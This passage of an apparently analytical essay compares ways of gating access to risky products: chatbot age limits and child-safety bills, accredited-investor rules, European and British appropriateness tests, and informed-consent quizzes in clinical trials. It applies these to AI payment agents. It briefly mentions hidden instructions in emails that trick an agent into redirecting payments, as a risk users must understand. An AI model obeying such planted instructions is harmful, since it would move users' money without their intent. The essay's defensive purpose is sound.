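- A July 2026 bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
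- The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced in June 2026, responds to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports.

It is unclear which approach will prevail. The House passed a package of online child safety measures on June 29, 2026, but several senators have called it "toothless", and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of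 their main products.

Anthropic already requires users of Claude to be at least 18, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot exclude children under 13, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The son may therefore use ChatGPT but not Claude, although he would need to understand similar weaknesses in both. The limit of 13 comes largely from COPPA, a 1990s privacy law that makes companies get parental consent before they collect personal information from children under 13, and it has little to do with understanding.

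EFF has opposed the GUARD Act from the start. Its original complaint, that a pupil might have to show identification to get help with algebra, applies much less now that the bill covers only AI companions, but its other objections still apply. EFF argues that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and that others will stay away to protect their privacy. Companies that fear large fines may block all young users or remove useful features. Parents could not make an exception for an isolated teenager who practises conversation with a chatbot. EFF also warns that hackers have repeatedly breached the firms that check ages. Opponents may also challenge such laws on constitutional free-speech grounds.

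### How often age checks get the age wrong

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, from identity documents to estimates from a face or from behaviour. Estimates are more convenient than documents but less accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six facial age estimation programs in 2024, and the best average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years. Programs may well have improved since, but an error of that size shows where the trouble lies. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in both directions, the chance that a person of true age $a$ passes a check with cut-off $c$ is:

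$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{a-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the errors, is about 3.9 years. The table shows calculated rather than measured results for a check at 18 and a stricter one that passes only people who look at least 25.

| True age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
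| 13 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The errors mostly affect people within a few years of the cut-off. The stricter check stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also stops nine in ten 20-year-olds, who would then have to show a document. The GUARD Act requires "reasonable certainty" that a user is an adult but sets no maximum error rate, so companies would have to guess how strict to make their checks.

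Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for a photograph. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict whether ChatGPT users are under 18, and that it would treat doubtful cases as minors. It gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the system would restrict or how many children it would miss. For instance, a teacher who asks for help with school exercises all day might look like a pupil.

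### Could a test of understanding replace the age limit?

For the payments agent, a test looks like a reasonable substitute for an age limit. The son can learn about the main dangers, such as hidden instructions in emails and transfers he can't reverse. He can also set the agent's limits when he is calm, and at 16 he probably reasons about as well as an adult in that state. A low spending limit would contain the damage if he later forgot what he had learned. A test would also treat him more fairly than an age limit, since it would stop an ill-informed 40-year-old too.

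For the companion chatbot, replacing the age limit with a test of understanding could make matters worse. Most of the Dutch patients over 11 were competent to decide about medical research, which is a harder subject than a typical chatbot quiz. If a companion company used a test of similar difficulty, many 12-year-olds would pass, perhaps a decade before their self-control had fully matured. Frei and Sparzynski's evidence suggests that their knowledge would not protect them much against emotional dependence. It also counts against the GUARD Act's requirement that every chatbot disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human.

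Knowledge also does little to protect users from some other harms. A child who can explain why sexual messages are harmful still receives them. A teenager in despair may have learned that chatbots give bad advice about self-harm, but will struggle to use that knowledge. Changing what the chatbot does, as the Kim–Husted bill proposes, protects these users whether or not they would have passed a test.

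A test could also supplement an age limit, much as Hein and colleagues suggest for medical research. A provider might exclude children under 13 from an agent that spends money, let adults use it under the ordinary rules, and give those in between a low spending limit once they pass a test and a parent agrees. The provider would still have to find out which users are in the middle group, so the objections about privacy and mistaken ages would remain unless the test replaced the age limit altogether.

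Either way, somebody has to judge the answers. Lord Fraser expected a professional body to discipline doctors who disregarded parents' wishes when it was convenient. A chatbot company that tests its own customers has no such body to discipline it, and it gains a user each time it lets somebody pass.

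## Deciding what counts as proof: wealth, credentials or an exam in investor rules

Financial regulators have tried several kinds of proof for the same risk. Suppose the bank customer wants to invest $20,000 in a friend's start-up. She could lose all of it, she may be unable to sell her shares for years, and the company doesn't have to publish the accounts that a listed company must. A regulator could ask how rich she is, whether she holds a financial licence, or whether she can pass an exam on these risks. American rules rely mostly on wealth and partly on licences, and the regulator is considering an exam. The EU, Britain and Singapore already make sellers assess what their customers know.

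### Wealth and the accredited investor rule

A private company in the United States can raise money without the disclosures of a public offering if it sells mainly to "accredited investors". An individual generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year, or $300,000 with a spouse, or a net worth above $1 million excluding the main home, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status, fund rules refresh*. People who meet one of these thresholds don't have to show that they understand investing.

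According to ACC Docket's *Redefining the Accredited Investor*, the rule is meant to ensure that investors understand the risks and can sustain the losses. Wealth is reasonable evidence that people can sustain losses but poor evidence that they understand the risks, since a surgeon or a lottery winner may never have read a balance sheet. ThinkAdvisor reported that in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote that it had used wealth as "a proxy for financial sophistication" and that wealth should not be the only way to show it.

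Wealth can even be a poor guide to whether someone can bear a loss. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) pointed out that some people qualify only because of retirement savings they cannot afford to risk. A retired teacher with $1.1 million in savings and no other income would count as accredited, although the money may have to last thirty years.

The SEC never indexed the thresholds to inflation. American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1982, when it adopted them, and 2022, so an income of $200,000 in 1982 bought about as much as $600,000 did in 2022. The SEC did tighten the rule once, in 2011, by excluding the value of people's homes. Even so, the share of households that qualify rose from 1.8% (1.51 million) in 1983 to 18.5% (24.3 million) in 2022, according to SEC staff estimates that Cooley PubCo (2023) reported. The share grew even though nobody had decided that more Americans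 could look after themselves as investors. Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag* noted that the staff expected it to reach nearly half within 20 years.

An AI company that reserved its most capable agent for an expensive subscription would also create a wealth test, even if it didn't intend to. The bank customer's subscription would be evidence that she can afford it and could perhaps absorb the loss from a mistaken transfer, but not that she knows how to prevent one.

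### Licences and the 2020 change

In 2020 the SEC also began to count people as accredited investors if they hold one of three securities licences, whatever their income. Series 7 is the general licence for selling securities, Series 82 covers private offerings, and Series 65 is for people who give investment advice. Holders must keep the licence in good standing but don't have to work in the field, according to Pillsbury's *SEC Expands Universe of Accredited Investors*.

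A licence is better evidence of knowledge than wealth is, because the holder has passed an exam. But getting one also depends partly on where people work. According to the SEC's order in the Federal Register (2020), nobody can sit the Series 7 or Series 82 exam without being associated with a member firm, so the bank customer couldn't take either even if she had taught herself the whole syllabus. And like the hacking certificates that Anthropic accepts, the exams test a skill that is related to the relevant one but different. Brokers learn to sell securities to other people, whereas the bank customer has to judge one company and decide how much of her own money to risk.

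Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, examined the personal accounts of Canadian financial advisers and found that they traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, much as their clients did. These were ordinary investments rather than start-ups, but the finding suggests that a licence is a weak guarantee of good decisions.

The SEC answered the question of who can afford to lose money by defining sophistication broadly. Its definition includes "the capacity to allocate investments" so as to avoid an unsustainable loss, according to the National Law Review. By this reasoning, a young broker with small savings doesn't need to meet a wealth threshold, because she knows to invest only a little. That is plausible for some brokers, but it assumes that she will act on that knowledge when a friend offers her a share in a promising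 company. If she doesn't, the rule doesn't limit how much she can invest.

The list of credentials may soon grow. In September 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on admitting accountants, certified financial planners, holders of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter, and people with licences in investment banking or research analysis.

### The proposed investor exam

The Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act would let anyone qualify as an accredited investor by passing an exam. The exam would cover financial statements, types of securities and the risks of investing in private companies, according to *Can You Make the Grade?* (2025). The SEC would have a year from enactment to establish the exam, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Additional Bill to Expand Accredited Investor Definition*. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would run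 it free of charge.

The bill also sets the exam's difficulty so that a financially sophisticated person should be unlikely to fail. That protects people from being wrongly blocked, but the bill doesn't limit how many unsophisticated people may pass. The pass mark was already a political issue when Congress considered an earlier exam bill. A critic named Bowman, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Bill mandating SEC test for accredited investors draws criticism*, complained that Republicans wanted nobody to fail and Democrats wanted nobody to pass, and called for an objective third party to write the questions.

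The House of Representatives passed a similar bill in 2023 and the current one on July 21, 2025. Shaw (2025), in *Private Equity Quietly Scores a Bipartisan Win in Congress*, reported that the 2025 bill passed by voice vote and that SIFMA, a Wall Street trade group, supported it. The current bill reached the Senate the next day, and Congress Docket's *Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act of 2025* listed no further action as of June 2026. In December 2025 the House passed the proposal again, by 302 votes to 123, as part of a larger package called the INVEST Act, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*.

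The SEC can designate new qualifications without waiting for Congress, and on September 30, 2026 it asked for comments on an exam that FINRA would develop. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it. According to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, the exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, take two hours and cost about $100, and a pass would last ten years. Someone who never used the knowledge could forget much of it before the pass expired.

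*Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* (Alois, 2026) describes an article in which Vlad Tenev, head of the brokerage Robinhood, argued for the change. Tenev said that promising companies now stay private much longer than Amazon did, which went public in 1997 valued at under half a billion dollars. When the earlier bill came up, Kurt Schacht of the CFA Institute had questioned the need for wider access because ordinary investors could already invest in most asset classes through other products. Both organizations have an interest in the outcome, since Robinhood might gain customers from an exam and the CFA Institute sells a rival credential.

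Each new route can only widen access, because a person needs just one of them. Let $W$ stand for meeting a wealth threshold, $C$ for holding an accepted credential and $E$ for passing the exam. An investor would then be accredited if:

$$W \lor C \lor E$$

The rule's two purposes call for something stricter. The investor should understand the risk ($U$) and be able to bear the loss ($B$):

$$U \land B$$

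The lottery winner qualifies through $W$ without understanding anything. The bank customer could qualify through $E$ and then invest the only $20,000 she has. An exam combined with a limit on the amount invested would come closer to serving both purposes. British guidance suggests that ordinary investors generally put no more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments, or $6,000 for somebody with $60,000. A spending limit could serve the same purpose for a payments agent.

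Passing the exam might also give people access to things it doesn't cover. In the same package, the SEC proposed letting advisers charge performance fees, meaning a share of the gains, to any accredited investor. The bank customer could pass an exam about start-ups and then be charged a kind of fee that other rules now reserve for richer clients. An AI company that accepted one certificate for several products would likewise have to watch for users gaining access to capabilities they hadn't been tested on.

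Even a well-informed investor may lack the facts she needs. Private loans rarely trade, so the funds that hold them have to estimate their value. Hunter warns that new investors could overpay if those estimates are too high. Studying for an exam can teach the bank customer that the price is an estimate, but not whether the estimate is right.

### What happens to people who fail

European law has long made investment sellers assess their customers, but it mostly lets those who fail buy anyway. Under the EU's main investment law, MiFID II, a firm that sells a complex product without giving advice must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer, who can still ask to buy it.

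Britain kept a similar general rule. *COBS 10 Appropriateness*, in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook, requires a firm to warn a customer if a product seems inappropriate for them, but lets the firm decide whether to go ahead if the customer insists. The firm can usually rely on what customers report about themselves, and where reasonable it can infer knowledge from experience. That inference seems generous, because someone can trade for five years and still do it badly.

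The EU's crowdfunding rules, adopted in 2020, require platforms to give inexperienced investors an entry test of knowledge and repeat it every two years. Platforms must also offer a simulation, based on income, assets and debts, of how large a loss the person could bear. Someone who does badly has to acknowledge a warning but can still invest, and then has four days to withdraw without giving a reason.

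Britain is stricter about a group of high-risk investments that includes peer-to-peer loans, shares in start-ups and, since October 2023, cryptoassets. The FCA was concerned that people were buying them with limited knowledge and limited ability to absorb losses, according to Capital Law's *New rules on financial promotion of high risk investments* (2023). New customers must wait at least 24 hours after asking to see an offer, and the firm must then make the options to continue and to leave equally prominent. They must also pass a test before investing. For a start-up, the suggested topics include losing the whole investment, being unable to sell, and having a holding diluted when the company issues more shares.

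People who fail can try again at once with different questions, but after a second consecutive failure, and each one after that, they have to wait at least 24 hours. The rules set no maximum number of attempts. If a customer has a chance $p$ of passing each time, the chance of passing within $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Someone who knows little and has a 30% chance each time would have an 83% chance of passing within five attempts, which could take about three days. Aspiring American brokers have had to wait 30 days after a first failure, but they are taking a professional exam and will be handling other people's money. FINRA will shorten its waits from January 19, 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers*).

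Singapore introduced its Customer Knowledge Assessment in 2012 for complex products that don't trade on an exchange. Despite the name, it largely checks credentials and experience. A customer can pass by having a relevant degree or professional qualification, several years of work in finance, or a record of recent trades in similar products. Someone who doesn't pass has to receive financial advice before buying. Providing this advice costs the firm more than displaying a warning, and it gives the customer guidance that a refusal would not.

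| Regime | Main evidence | Who assesses it | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accredited investor rule | Income, net worth or a licence | The seller or its agent | Largely shut out of private offerings |
| EU general rule | Reported knowledge and experience | The seller | Warning |
| EU crowdfunding | Knowledge test and loss simulation | The platform | Warning that the investor must acknowledge |
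| UK general rule | Reported knowledge and experience | The seller | Warning, then the seller decides |
| UK high-risk investments | Knowledge test | The seller | Blocked until the customer passes |
| Singapore, as introduced | Education, work or trading record | The seller | Advice before purchase |

A warning is kinder than a refusal to people who failed because of a bad question or a bad day. It is also easier to ignore, especially for the overconfident customers who need it most. But warnings let a firm check whether its test predicts anything, an advantage regulators seem to have neglected. Because people who fail can still buy, the firm can compare their later results with those of people who passed, which it couldn't do if the test blocked them. An AI company could run its test for a few months without enforcing it and see whether the people who fail have more accidents.

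### Losses among customers who were assessed

The best-known loss figures are for contracts for difference, which are bets on the price of a share, currency or commodity, usually magnified with borrowed money. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on them, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. The EU's general rule required firms to assess their customers, so most of these people had either passed the assessment or gone ahead after a warning.

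A large majority of accounts lost money despite the assessment, so it clearly did not make the product safe. It may still have been useful, since even more people might have lost money without it, and some customers may have understood the odds and gambled anyway. The authority responded mainly by changing the product. It limited how much customers could borrow and prevented them from losing more than the money in their accounts.

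Research on financial education gives broader evidence on whether knowledge changes conduct, but the two best-known reviews disagree. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 studies and found that courses and similar programmes explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. The effect faded, and even long courses made almost no difference after 20 months. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants and concluded that financial education works, on average raising knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improving behaviour by about 0.1.

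Much of the disagreement is about presentation. For two groups of equal size, a correlation $r$ between taking a course and behaving well corresponds to a difference of $d$ standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Explaining 0.1% of the variation ($r^2 = 0.001$) corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. The average effect is small in both reviews. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the earlier result would move a typical person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 52.5% of people, and the later one to ahead of 54%.

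Several differences probably explain the remaining gap. Kaiser and colleagues had many more randomised experiments, including recent ones, and they excluded weaker kinds of study. They used a statistical model that lets the true effect vary between programmes, which stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. They also judged the result against education in other subjects, where effects of this size are normal. They did not find the rapid fading that Fernandes and colleagues had reported, though few experiments follow people for years. The later review is the better guide to what a course can do, but the benefit it describes is modest.

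Neither review tests a comprehension gate, which could work by selection as well as by teaching if the people who pass are already more careful. Fernandes and colleagues found that people's scores on knowledge tests predicted their behaviour better than attending a course did, but the link shrank a good deal once they accounted for traits such as how much people plan ahead with money. This suggests that the knowledge itself matters less than it first appeared, which weakens the case for teaching it. A score can still be useful for a gate even if it mostly picks out people who plan ahead. But it may predict behaviour less well once it decides who gets access, because impulsive people would then have a reason to memorise the answers.

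### When the seller is the examiner

In most of these regimes, the firm that assesses the customer earns money if the customer gets through. Suppose the firm earns a fee $f$ from each customer it admits. The customer has a probability $p$ of suffering a loss $h$ that a proper test would have prevented, and the firm expects to bear only a share $s$ of that loss through complaints and fines. A firm that thinks only of profit will admit the customer whenever:

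$$f > p\,s\,h$$

In an invented case, a firm charges a £50 fee to admit a customer who could lose £5,000, and it expects to bear 2% of any loss. The firm gains by admitting anyone whose chance of the loss is below 50%. If it had to bear the whole loss, that threshold would fall to 1%. Regulators can use fines to raise the firm's share of the loss, $s$, or have someone else run the test, but telling the firm to write better questions doesn't change its incentives.

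The FCA reviewed 13 peer-to-peer lending and crowdfunding firms a few months after the strict British rules took effect. Its *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments* (2023) reports that parts of some firms' tests appeared designed to ensure that customers passed. Customers could pass two of the tests without understanding the questions. In one, the three options followed patterns such as true, true, false, and the odd one out was always correct. In the other, the correct answer was always much longer than the others.

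Other firms weakened the process in less obvious ways. Some reused the same questions after a customer failed, with the answers reordered. Some picked questions at random, so a customer might never be asked about an important risk. Customers must state their investor category before the test, and some firms suggested responses that would qualify them or invited those who fitted no category to try again. Marketing teams at several firms objected to prominent risk warnings because these would put off investors.

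The findings come from a small sample in one industry, and the review didn't measure how many customers these flaws let through. Some of the firms had done good work. Most firms required customers to answer every question correctly, and some permanently locked out those who kept failing. The FCA found the flaws because it could inspect the tests and visit the firms. No regulator currently does this for the half-hour courses that universities require for ChatGPT, though a university earns nothing extra when a student passes.

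An American bill from July 2026 could make the conflict worse. Almazora (2026) reported in *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* that professional advice from an adviser or a broker-dealer would count towards accredited status. Unless the bill prevents it, the person whose advice helps a client qualify could also earn a fee from what the client then buys.

FINRA would be a more independent examiner for the investor exam. It belongs to the brokerage industry, which would gain from a larger pool of accredited investors. But FINRA would not earn a commission on what successful candidates buy, and it would collect the $100 whether or not they passed. It would also have no competitors, whereas rival issuers of the AI Driver's Licence would be under pressure to make their exams easy. A single outside examiner would avoid that problem for AI companies too, if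 they couldn't switch to a more lenient one.

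## Writing the questions and setting the pass mark: medical consent

An independent examiner has less reason to write an easy test but still has to write a good one, a problem medical researchers have worked on for decades. They generally need people's informed consent before enrolling them in a study, and some use a quiz to check that volunteers know what they are agreeing to. Passing should show that a volunteer knows enough to decide for herself. A comprehension gate for an AI agent also has to keep out people who would use it unsafely, so consent research is a better guide to measuring understanding than to predicting how people will behave.

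Informed consent in research goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) explains that volunteers must be free to refuse and capable of deciding. Researchers must tell them about the study's purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives, and the volunteers must understand this before they decide. Laws on mental capacity require less. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults can generally decide for themselves unless an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. They don't have to pass a test first, and neither do most research volunteers. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) reported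 that volunteers' understanding usually wasn't assessed at all.

### Four abilities

Suppose a man with high blood pressure is thinking of joining a drug trial. A computer will assign half the volunteers at random to the new drug and half to a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. Researchers commonly distinguish four abilities that he needs:

- Understanding: he can explain in his own words that some volunteers will get the placebo.
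- Appreciation: he accepts that he may be one of them.
- Reasoning: he can work out that his blood pressure might then go untreated for months, and compare this with staying on his present pills.
- Expressing a choice: he can say clearly whether he wants to join.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that 76 patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding benefits and risks.

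The man's signature on a consent form establishes none of the four. He may have signed without reading, or because he thought he couldn't refuse. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients in poorer countries don't turn down a study because they fear their doctor's disapproval.

### Three ways to measure them

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), an interview, is the most thorough of the common instruments. The interviewer describes the study, asks 21 questions about it and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a version in which 13 questions cover understanding, for a maximum of 26 points. In a related version for medical treatment, the interviewer tests reasoning by checking whether patients compare the options and mention consequences that nobody has pointed out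 to them, which is hard to do from memory alone.

The MacCAT-CR scores each ability separately, which prevents a good memory from hiding poor reasoning, but it has no pass mark. The interviewer uses the scores as a guide, according to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. Two interviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same scores.

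The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is quicker and does have a pass mark, 14.5 out of 20. One of its ten questions is "What is the purpose of the study that was just described to you?" Another has people describe some of the risks. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down which answers will earn 0, 1 or 2 points. On the risks question in a study that takes blood, "the needle could leave a bruise or make me faint" might earn 2, "it might hurt" 1, and "nothing can go wrong" 0.

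The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), designed for cancer trials, has two parts. In the first, people agree or disagree with 20 statements, or say they are unsure. In the second, they rate how well they understood 14 aspects of the study.

| | MacCAT-CR | UBACC | QuIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Interview | Short interview | Written questionnaire |
| Time | About 20 minutes | About 5 minutes | About 7 minutes |
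| Covers | All four abilities | Understanding, appreciation, reasoning | Knowledge, and how well people think they understand |
| Typical item | Explain what will happen in the study | Is this mainly research or mainly treatment? | Are all the treatments in this trial standard ones? |

Something like the UBACC looks the most practical for an AI agent. It is short, and half of its questions concern appreciation, according to *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, a review of such questionnaires. Appreciation matters here because the bank customer may know that hidden instructions can fool agents in general but assume that nobody would bother to target hers.

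### The same fact in different questions

The format of a question can change the result a good deal. South African researchers used four methods to assess understanding among 59 people, most of them candidates for early HIV vaccine trials. The participants rated their own understanding, answered true-false questions, said what should happen in made-up cases, and explained the trial as if to a friend. According to aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, 86% understood well enough by their own rating and 82% by the true-false questions, but only 69% by their explanations and 67% by the made-up cases.

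One topic was false positives, since an HIV vaccine can produce antibodies that make an uninfected person later test positive for HIV. One participant passed the true-false questions on this, then explained that a false positive meant the woman tested "was not faithful". A volunteer who believes that could ruin a marriage because of a false positive.

Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, gave 35 adults both closed and open questions on four difficult topics. Participants scored highest on the false positive when the questions were closed (an average of 0.84 out of 1) and lowest on it when they were open (0.4). A trainer who saw only the closed-question scores would have spent extra teaching time on the wrong topics.

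Lindegger and colleagues conclude that open questions measure understanding better. They are probably right, but on most topics scores on the open questions also correlated more strongly with years of schooling, so some people may have understood but struggled to explain what they knew. A mixture of formats, which they recommend for practical use, seems safer than open questions alone.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same*, is that they measure whether people recognise the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. The bank customer needs to recall it when her agent asks her to approve a payment, because the request won't list "this may be a trick" as a possible answer. A better question would describe the situation and let her say in her own words what she would do: "Your agent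 says the electricity company has new bank details. What do you do next?" Somebody has to mark these answers, which is one reason companies may want to use a language model.

Questions that require an inference can also expose gaps in understanding. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) reports that participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only 35% of participants got the one inferential question right. Because there was only one such question, its wording may explain the low score.

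Translation can ruin a question. Chaisson and colleagues studied a trial in Botswana that tested a drug for preventing tuberculosis in people with HIV. Its quiz included the true statement that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage. Eight translators later agreed that the Setswana version said the medicine would help protect the liver, so people who understood it and answered "false" would have been marked wrong under the original answer key. Five of the eight also translated the phrase for "sugar pill", meaning a placebo, as "diabetes pill". The trial's staff had checked the consent form by translating it back into English, and a similar check of the quiz before its first use might have caught both problems.

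### Choosing the pass mark

Volunteers in Botswana needed 16 correct answers out of 20, all true or false. Someone who guesses every answer has less than a 1% chance of reaching 16, but guessing can help a half-informed person a lot. If someone knows $k$ of $n$ answers and guesses the rest, each with a chance $g$ of being right, the chance of reaching a pass mark $c$ above $k$ is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=c-k}^{n-k} \binom{n-k}{j} g^{\,j} (1-g)^{n-k-j}$$

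The table applies this to three people taking a 20-question test.

| Answers the person knows | True-false, pass mark 16 | True-false, pass mark 18 | Four options, pass mark 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64% | 14% | 11% |
| 15 | 97% | 50% | 76% |
| 17 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Raising the pass mark to 18 keeps out most people who know only 12 answers, but also blocks one in eight of those who know 17. Offering four options instead of two, without raising the pass mark, keeps out slightly more of the first group and lets everyone in the second group through, so it makes sense to improve the questions first.

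The usual way to base a pass mark on data is to test people whose capacity somebody has already judged in another way, then count how many capable people pass and how many incapable people fail at each possible mark. The UBACC's developers chose 14.5 this way. *Promoting successful participation* reports that 89% of the people with capacity scored above that mark and nobody without capacity did. In other groups, some people without capacity may score above it. As with the Dutch interview for children, the method can only reproduce the judgement it starts from. For an AI agent, a designer would want to start from records of safe and unsafe use.

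Without such data, examiners often use the Angoff method. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that they would answer each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark, so ten questions with an average estimate of 0.8 give a pass mark of 8. The method relies on experts being able to picture a beginner, which is difficult for people who have known the subject for years.

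The designer must also weigh the harm of admitting unsafe users against the harm of blocking safe ones. Among the hypothetical 1,000 applicants for an AI system, the higher pass mark kept out another 30 unsafe users but also blocked another 120 safe ones. Raising the pass mark is worthwhile only if admitting an unsafe user does more than four times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems likely if the agent can empty a bank account, but doubtful if it can spend only $20 a week.

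A total score can also hide a dangerous gap. The Straits Institute avoids this by letting the weakest area decide the result. A volunteer in Botswana could pass while believing that he would know whether he was taking the placebo, that the drug couldn't harm his liver and that he wasn't allowed to leave the trial. Nearly a quarter of people got the question about leaving wrong when they first took the quiz. Chaisson and colleagues suggest that researchers work out which questions matter most. People could then be required to get those right, whatever their total.

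### What participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people in clinical trials, or of the parents and guardians who had decided for them.

| Topic | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
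| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation (assignment by chance) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The averages are rough because the individual studies varied widely, but about a quarter of participants didn't know they could leave, and nearly half couldn't name a single risk. Understanding of these topics did not improve significantly over 30 years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that trials have become more complicated and that their analysis may have missed a small improvement. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) also found that patients' understanding was limited.

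Many participants also confused research with treatment meant to help them personally, which is known as the therapeutic misconception. Tam and colleagues measured this by counting people who didn't realise that the benefit was uncertain, and put the share at nearly 38%. The misconception was more common in phase I trials, which mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Yet participants in these trials were more likely than others to understand the risks and their right to leave. They could have done well on a quiz about side effects while misjudging how likely the trial was to help them.

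In a study of 15 people in a diabetes trial, *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, all 15 said they had known they were joining a clinical trial, but 13 agreed that all its treatments were standard for their condition. The sample is tiny, but *Complex realities* reports a similar misunderstanding in a larger survey in Kenya. A year after a malaria vaccine trial for children began recruiting, 60.5% of 200 parents thought its main purpose was to treat or help the children taking part. Only 15% knew that a child who got the trial vaccine could still catch malaria. A parent who thinks a child is immune may stop using a bed net.

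Some of these parents may have understood at first and forgotten during the year. But reminding people of the facts doesn't necessarily correct a therapeutic misconception, since a hopeful patient can recite that the benefit is uncertain and still privately expect to benefit. To check for this, the UBACC includes a question about whether people might get nothing out of taking part.

### Quizzes that decide who can enrol

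Some trials use the quiz to decide who can take part. Three early HIV vaccine trials in Soweto used an assessment of understanding to help decide who was eligible (Laher, Mamba and colleagues, 2012, *Screen failure in phase I HIV clinical trials in Soweto, South Africa*). Pass marks and the number of retakes vary. A Kenyan study of people's willingness to join an HIV vaccine trial required 8 out of 10 and allowed two attempts. A trial in Tanzania of vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, required more than 90% and allowed two retakes. Girls of 12 and over took the test themselves, while a parent or guardian took it for younger girls.

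The Botswana trial used such a gate on a large scale. About 80% of the people who enrolled had passed the quiz on their first attempt. Those who failed discussed the study again with a nurse and retook the quiz. Of the more than 4,000 people who agreed to screening, only 25 were excluded for failing twice. The gate's main effect was therefore that about one in five of those who enrolled had the study explained to them again.

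However, when staff began repeating the quiz during the trial, without removing anyone who failed, only 63% passed the first repeat, which some people took about two years after enrolling. The pass rate rose to 72% and then 76% on the next two repeats, perhaps because nurses went over the information again each time, or because people who understood the study were more likely to stay. People who had needed two attempts to enrol had roughly half the odds of passing these later quizzes. Passing on the second attempt was evidently weaker evidence of lasting knowledge, so an AI company might retest those users sooner.

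A Nairobi study that deliberately infected volunteers with malaria was much stricter, requiring them to answer every question correctly within three attempts. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* reports that all 146 people screened needed at least two attempts and 55% needed three, even though the researchers had recruited at medical schools and doctors had explained the study to each person individually. When nobody passes the first time, the first attempt is part of the teaching. If the questions stay the same, the third attempt may partly measure memory of the corrections.

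### Improving understanding

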